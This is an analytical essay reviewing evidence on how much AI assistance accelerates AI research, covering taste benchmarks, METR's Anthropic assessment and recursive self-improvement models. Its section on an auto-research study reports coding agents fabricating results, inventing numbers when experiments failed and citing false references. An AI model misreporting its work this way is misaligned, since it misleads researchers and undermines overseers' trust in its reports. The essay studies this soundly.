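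The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice on 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers agreed on 77 per cent, by checking which proposal in each pair scored higher among people who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

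Because the test has only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 may be only slightly better than a coin toss, and nearly all the other models scored within the range that chance could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on other benchmarks does not seem to have carried over to this one.

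Some of the models' mistakes have little to do with taste. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Each proposal came with the question that had prompted it, and models gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered that question, although they were told not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time. Asking the models in a better way might therefore close part of the gap.

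The human figure also somewhat overstates how well people do. Before the discussions, and counting the less confident judgements, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time on proposals that answered the same question. Some of them had misread the text. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would have succeeded.

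Other tests compare models' judgements with what happened later. For *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by trial and error. They ranked the papers by how quickly other researchers went on to cite them, then gave models short summaries and asked which of two papers would do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were bad at this. But these are 2025 models, and the study tested no people for comparison. Papers also gather citations for many reasons besides the quality of the idea, and Mahajan and colleagues suspected that citations were a flawed measure.

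*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger and more recent study, gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered many of the same tasks and general methods as the papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

That alone does not show that the models' ideas were worse, since a good idea can be one that nobody else had. So experts also reviewed the proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, so the models do not seem to have found good directions that people had missed.

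In Ruthenis's model, language models can therefore greatly increase the number of ideas while lowering their average quality. Senior researchers would then have more ideas to read and no better basis for choosing among them.

### What people find when they check the work

Testing ideas also depends on reports that researchers can believe. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* shows what can go wrong when models run whole projects. In the study, three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code) each tried 13 computer science topics three times. The agents ran models from early 2026 and produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

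An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of ten, about the same as human submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference. But it hardly distinguished good papers from bad. It gave accepted human papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, whereas human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02.

Two of the study's authors then checked every paper against its code, its logs and its references.

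| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code or the results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited for the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run, and Claude Code occasionally made up numbers when an experiment failed. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Repeating some of the projects with Codex on more powerful processors did not raise the average score from AI reviewers that could also see the code, which fell slightly from 4.51 to 4.26.

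Codex's record is the most encouraging for using models as research assistants. Its papers were mostly small, careful studies, and it labeled many of them as pilots. A person who gets an honest small study can ask for a bigger one. A false number is much worse, because it can mislead a whole research group, and finding it requires going through the files. The study does not show how often people supervising the work would have caught these problems earlier.

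Newer models would probably do better in most of these respects, but the inflated results in InnovationEval showed that they are still not fully reliable.

### What still needs people

Models increasingly choose the next experiment when the problem is fixed and a score shows whether a change helped. A researcher can give a model like Opus 5.5 a goal and 40 hours on a GPU, and expect it to choose experiments at least as well as many experts. This weakens the argument that models can't do much about a shortage of computing power, since better choices get more out of the same computers.

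Deciding whether a result is real is harder to hand over to a model. Jaffe and Sherburn read through the attempts and found that the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A model could presumably learn this habit, and in the meantime a person can require it.

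Models also do worse when they have to work out for themselves what to measure. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data that models normally used to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's taste score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have struggled too. But the search for a missing key idea would probably be more like the harder version, because nobody yet has a good way to score theories of how minds work.

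People also still decide which problems are worth working on and which methods go into the largest training runs. Models have done worst on tests of this kind of judgement, and none of those tests involves decisions on the scale of a 100,000-GPU run like GPT-6 Astra's. Models may be slow to learn to make such decisions because there are very few examples to learn from. A company makes only a few of these decisions a year and rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

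## How much AI research has sped up so far

Programmers who use AI usually say that it makes them faster. In 2025, METR tested this in a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor.

Before starting the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, as METR (2026) restates in a later update.

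Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current models. The mistaken belief still matters because much of the later evidence comes from asking researchers how much AI speeds them up.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools but had trouble measuring the effect. It had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long they spent on each task. The raw results showed some evidence of a speedup. METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

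The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, chosen at random, and eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This speedup is relative to Opus 4.6, so the speedup over having no AI could be considerably larger. The pilot also covered only one task, which had an obvious score.

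### Asking the staff

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how much its models help them, and their estimates have risen quickly. An early survey of heavy users found a median gain of 2x, according to the forum commenter wunan. In spring 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview, then a new internal model, was about 4x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the average at about 12x for the most capable internal model.

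Ryan Greenblatt discusses the fourfold productivity figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold speedup of researchers would have to cover everything the staff do, including meetings and thinking, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely at the time.

Survey respondents may define a speedup more loosely. A researcher who now makes ten graphs in the time one used to take might report a tenfold speedup, even though she would have made only two of them by hand and the other eight are worth little to her.

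METR criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing what its staff said about the model. METR thought the survey was little evidence either way because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

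METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. But it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal well before fully automating it, which is the possibility that matters for assistance.

Anthropic's other figures are easier to count than opinions but about as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports two more figures that Anthropic released in June 2026. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. And in a recurring test where each new model tries to speed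 up some training code, the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The test starts from the same unimproved code each time, whereas engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains Claude, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains Claude 52 times faster than it did.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster overall but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The article also reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged. The private version of the risk report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly be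 above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a threshold, so it matters whether the figure is just above or just below two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock-market listing in November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

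### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far on the progress speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR saw the scores of unreleased models, but it did not ask to try those models and was not given the chance.

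Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

#### How the index works

To say that progress has doubled, METR needed to measure it, so it used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark can't track progress over several years, because early models score almost nothing on it and later ones get nearly everything right.

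The index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is a number for each benchmark that sets how steeply scores rise. A program looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the scores that models have actually achieved. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50 per cent. With *a* at 0.1, a model ten points better would score 73 per cent, one 20 points better 88 per cent, and one 40 points better 98 per cent. Since models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

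Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's models have improved on this scale at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the newer trend as 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. The index also has no natural unit, so whether going from 140 to 150 is as much progress as going from 150 to 160 depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. When METR varied such assumptions, the estimated acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1, which is hardly any, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about as well as the main one.

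Including the models of all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested the gap could be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Capability estimates are also less reliable at the top of the scale, because Anthropic's newest models get close to full marks on more and more of the benchmarks. In the example above, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98 per cent and one 50 points above it scores 99, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated capability.

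The choice of baseline matters as well. If Anthropic happened to have a slow period before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration, and METR lists this among the ways it could be wrong. (Cotra describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025, but Brinsa and Bot Mutiny both give the longer period.)

The unreleased models make a real change of pace more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no other change of pace, but the newer internal models make that hard to maintain. dprkay refitted the data and found that a jump with Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one fit quite well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, though less than METR's main estimate.

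#### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each stage of training, so it could check whether compute growth had sped up. If it had not, the extra progress must have come from something else, such as better methods or data.

Methods can improve for reasons other than AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. But METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Brinsa says Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

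The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of that is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Pace compared with before | Speedup due to AI, if it causes 80% of the extra | Speedup due to AI, if it causes half |
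|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The second column of speedups is there because some people think 80 per cent is too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's figure leaves out experiment compute. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computers to test them on. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its experiment compute to match, progress is twice as fast. Doubling the labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, so AI's direct share of the speedup is 46 per cent. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below half.

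This seems right as a matter of accounting, but the indirect effect also counts when asking whether language models bring AGI closer. The models contributed to the purchase if Anthropic bought the computers because AI had given its researchers more to do with them, but not if it would have bought them anyway.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance was the main cause of the speedup in Anthropic's models in late 2025. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents with that because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by about the same amount. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, and each company sped up once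 for the same reason. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again on top of that, nostalgebraist would expect the best models in the world to be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not.

Epoch AI found evidence of the earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. In the pattern that fitted best, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. So a new training method can double the pace of improvement without much help from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks part of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, for instance because of reinforcement learning, although he accepts that AI contributed a lot.

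METR would presumably answer that the cause has changed over time. It grants that other factors mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and claims only that AI is most of the reason for the current pace. One way to decide between the two accounts would be to look at how Anthropic found its recent improvements and how much work each one took. METR saw such evidence, but Anthropic did not let METR publish most of it.

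#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

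Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including the 80 per cent figure. There is some reason to trust it, because METR could say where a redaction affected its findings and disclosed awkward details about itself, such as a team member having received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR also admitted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

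The details METR could publish about the work fit the case for assistance well. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because each took a day or two to code, and that with AI the staff test far more. Demski predicted this. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life". So nearly all of the speedup METR attributes to AI came from helping people. Cotra infers from the doubling that the people must be working many times faster.

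Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is surprising because several of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected a shortage of experiment compute to cancel out most of the help from language models. The speedup also surprised well-informed people such as Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

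### Other companies' examples

For other companies, the evidence is mostly of single improvements. In its announcement of GPT-5.6, which METR quotes, OpenAI says that the model launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small program that predicts a large model's next words so that the large model only has to check them. The resulting improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 per cent. OpenAI was thus using its model to do research labour, but making models cheaper to run does not by itself show that research has sped up.

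In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, had found a way to make one frequently used calculation 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the calculation took up about a twentieth of the training time. As in the 60-day project, where a tenfold gain in coding produced only a 1.4-fold gain overall, speeding up one part of the work sped up the whole by much less.

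### Discoveries that anyone can count

If AI were making research much faster everywhere, the results should appear in public records. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for them in August 2026. They plotted discoveries over time in computer security, mathematics and optimisation, whether or not AI was credited, and checked if the lines had become steeper around January 2026.

In security they had, and sharply. The table shows how many flaws the makers of some widely used software disclosed.

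| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 | Up to | Of these, marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 26 |

In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45 per cent over the previous six months, while the number that attackers used rose by only 10 per cent. Many of the additional discoveries may therefore matter less than the older ones, though attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw.

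In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found a likely acceleration that was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, up from 377 in January, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists of open problems during the year, one of them only in part. This part of their note is now badly out of date. It counted the Riemann hypothesis among the open problems, and within four months the many results that djbinder counted had made the acceleration in mathematics obvious.

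The finding on optimisation is the most relevant to AI research and the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI assistance matters a great deal. Cunningham and Rush collected seven long records of algorithm improvements, and none showed a clear change of pace. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and was still doing so. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, had improved by 13, 9, 13 and less than 1 per cent in its last four yearly releases. In the NanoGPT speedrun, only five of the improvements were credited to AI, and they made up a fairly small share of the total. Progress there had become more regular since September 2025, possibly because of uncredited AI help.

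They found this puzzling, since language models had been improving individual algorithms cheaply for months. They suggest that people may have spent far more on looking for security flaws than on optimisation, or that models may be worse at optimisation. The records may also be too sparse to show a change, or companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret. Anthropic also limited how much its public Fable 5 model would help with building frontier language models, so outsiders could not make full use of it for this kind of work.

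METR's assessment of Anthropic, three months later, gives some support to the secrecy explanation. Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast with no change in the growth of training compute, so the company is probably finding better methods faster, and it had METR's estimates of its algorithmic progress removed. But an AI company also has more computers, more staff and more kinds of improvement to look for than the volunteers who work on Stockfish. Both findings could be correct if assistance helps a lot where many options are unexplored and only a little where people have already tried most of them. That would fit Nesov's suggestion that quick experiments are most useful when researchers have new parts to combine.

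### Longer tasks and what the tests leave out

METR also tracks what models can do alone. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large number of tasks, then measures how often a model succeeds at them. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

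The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

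This measures ability, not how much models speed up research. A model that succeeds at three-day tasks half the time is much more useful to someone who can quickly tell which ones it got right than to someone who has to redo the work to find out. In one study in METR's *Notes*, METR asked people who maintain software projects to judge code that agents had written for a standard benchmark. All of it had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the maintainers would have refused about half of it. The agents in that study date from before March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

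In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt similarly limits his forecast to certain kinds of work. He expected models to have time horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to verify and don't need many new ideas, but he did not extend that forecast to work that is hard to check or needs more invention. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though improvement on such tasks is inherently difficult to quantify.

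AECI has the same limitation, since it is built from benchmarks, and benchmarks need answers that somebody can mark. METR regards the link between its doubling and broader real-world ability as uncertain. For the dispute over key ideas, the limitation is more serious than a margin of error, because nobody can tell from the scores whether a gain came from many small improvements or one deep idea. Suppose that Anthropic's researchers, with AI's help, find a hundred small improvements to training in the time that fifty used to take. The index would rise twice as fast, but it would also do so if they had found fifty small improvements and one deep idea that raised scores as much as the other fifty. If someone at the company had a key idea for AGI that did nothing for benchmark scores in its first year, the index would not reflect it during that year.

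Benson-Tilsen can therefore accept METR's figure and still say that Anthropic is doing the wrong thing twice as fast. It is harder for him to maintain that AI helps only with typing, because writing code faster would double a company's pace of improvement, on any measure, only if coding was what held it back. The relevant number for Demski's argument is how often AI companies change their methods in a way that matters as much as reasoning training did, which he put at about once every two years up to 2025. Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress might show whether that rate has changed, but METR, which saw them, could not publish them.

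## How a faster researcher changes the date of AGI

If a company starts improving its models twice as fast, the wait for AGI halves only if everything else still needed for AGI also speeds up. The wait also depends on whether the pace stays doubled, keeps rising or falls back.

### The wait for ideas

Faster coding alone could not make the 60-day project more than 1.5 times faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out this kind of limit in 1967, when engineers hoped to speed up programs by running them on many processors at once. According to Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

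1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Here 1 − *p* is the time that the unchanged work still takes, and *p*/*s* is what remains of the time for the rest. However large *s* gets, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs ten years of waiting for key ideas and ten years of building and testing. If language models make the building and testing ten times faster, *p* is one half and *s* is 10, so the whole process becomes about 1.8 times faster and AGI arrives in 11 years instead of 20. However fast building and testing became, the total could not fall below ten years.

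This calculation assumes that faster testing doesn't make ideas come sooner. Demski expects people to have better ideas when they get quick answers. If the ideas came entirely from testing, the first ten years would shrink as well, and AGI would arrive in two years. The table adds a smaller speedup and a case in which half of the wait depends on testing.

| How much of the ten-year wait depends on testing | Years to AGI if testing and building are ten times faster | Years to AGI if they are twice as fast |
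|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 15 |
| Half | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| All | 2 | 10 |

Two people could agree on everything else, including how much the models speed up testing, and still disagree about whether AGI is 11 years away or two. In the right-hand column, which is closer to the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, the same disagreement changes the date by only five years. The disagreement will therefore matter more if the models become more useful.

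### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the parts Anthropic redacted.

Cotra starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If the old pace of progress was 1 and algorithms contributed a share *f*, growth in training compute contributed 1 − *f*. If the pace rises to 2 while training compute grows at the same rate as before, algorithms must contribute 2 − (1 − *f*), or 1 + *f*. They used to contribute *f*, so they must be advancing (1 + *f*)/*f* times as fast. That is 3 if *f* is one half, and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to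 3 because nobody is sure how large the overall speedup is or how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers need experiment compute as well as labour to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, and that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

*L*^½ × *E*^½

where *L* is labour and *E* is experiment compute. If *E* grows only as fast as it did before, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, because the square root of nine is three. Her range of 2 to 3 for algorithms becomes a range of about 4 to 9 for labour.

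She then allows for diminishing returns. A group that works faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, and the next ones take more work. Suppose each improvement takes two per cent more work than the last. A group that finds 50 a year needs 2.7 times as much work per improvement by the end of the year, while a group that finds 100 needs 7.2 times as much. The faster group starts the year doing twice as much work as the slower one, but to keep finding improvements twice as fast, it must end the year doing more than five times as much. Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

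Taking this into account, Cotra estimates that labour would need to speed up perhaps tenfold. She calls the figure very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold average in the staff's informal polls. She thinks making a researcher ten times faster is worth much more than giving that person nine colleagues.

The result depends heavily on her assumptions about the overall speedup and the importance of labour. This table keeps *f* at one half and leaves out diminishing returns. The last three columns show how much labour must increase for different values of the exponent on *L*, where the exponents on *L* and *E* sum to one.

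| Overall speedup from AI | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Labour, if its exponent is 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 214 |

Even with Cotra's equal exponents, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall change of pace allows anything from about 3 to 25.

#### If labour can't replace computers

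Cotra's formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computers. If every experiment took equal human time and machine time, one after the other, Amdahl's law would apply. Nine times the labour would then make algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour could triple its speed.

Under that assumption, faster researchers alone could not explain a doubled pace of overall progress when *f* is one half. Anthropic would also need more compute for experiments or a better choice of experiments. Poor substitution would also mean that most of the possible gain from faster researchers had already happened, whereas Cotra's formula puts no limit on that gain.

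The evidence on this is thin. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily the companies could substitute labour for research compute. The two versions of their model gave different answers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest two ways AI companies could find out more. The companies could give extra staff to some teams and extra computers to others at random, an experiment the researchers note would be expensive. Or they could simply ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

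### Why compounding matters more than today's speedup

Better models may help researchers more, which leads to still better models. The table below shows how much this feedback could change the date of AGI, assuming that progress now runs at twice the old pace and that AGI would take either ten or forty more years at the old pace.

| What happens to the doubled pace | Ten years' worth of progress takes | Forty years' worth takes |
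|---|---|---|
| The extra progress halves every year | 8.6 years | 38.6 years |
| It stays at double | 5 years | 20 years |
| It doubles again every two years | 2.9 years | 6.0 years |
| It doubles again every year | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |

Quadrupling the progress needed for AGI quadruples the time it takes if the pace of research doubles once and stays there, but adds less than two years if the pace doubles every year. Someone who expects the pace to keep doubling can therefore accept that AGI needs much more progress than people think and still expect it soon. The argument fails if part of that progress requires waiting that faster research can't shorten.

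*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the dividing line with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. The number is a measure of how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows over successive generations of models if the number is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

A company can progress quickly with a reproduction number below one, for example because its researchers were very productive to begin with. The number can also pass one before anybody notices an acceleration. METR's measurement of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with a number above or below one, although Mowshowitz points out that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic.

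#### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and researchers, tried to estimate where the line lies. They ask when AI would keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computers. Their condition is

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

The first term, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines human labour, AI labour and experiment compute. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The last term, *c*, is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. It is about 6.5. The middle term, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the index. The condition holds if *u* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

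Raising a model by one point without more training compute takes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. With *r* at 1, research effort also has to grow by 15 per cent for each point, or the pace will drop. Companies have mostly achieved that growth by hiring people and buying chips. If each one-point improvement in the model itself increases research effort by more than 15 per cent, the pace rises even without new people or chips.

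Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. The economists estimate that the actual gain per point has been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026, which the economists think is very likely too high. Even that gain comes to only about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. An average of 15 per cent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

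Cotra's tenfold figure doesn't meet that test because it is for labour alone. Under her assumption of equal exponents, ten times the labour raises research effort only about 3.2 times, or 7 per cent per point over 16 points. That average could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

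In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft. Its inputs are rough. For example, the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year dates from 2024, and other estimates range up to ten times. The economists also assumed that research effort was still tripling each year, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

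### How an acceleration could fade

The condition may hold for a while and then fail. The economists expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose the compute needed for training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI reduces only one of them. Progress is fast until the other process accounts for most of the remaining compute, and then it slows down, as in Amdahl's law. Improvements can also reach a limit. If code already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

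Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot takes the low-hanging fruit first, so a quick start is little evidence of how much of the tree it can reach. The agents in Karpathy's autoresearch found many improvements in half a day, but that doesn't mean they would find as many in the next half-day.

The economists' model also allows for an acceleration that stays narrow. AI might keep improving at tasks that a computer can check, including optimising training code, without finding what they call "major breakthroughs" that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's position, on which the feedback could sustain itself on benchmarks while AGI got little closer. But the economists add that a narrow system might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples,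 which could turn narrow progress into broad progress.

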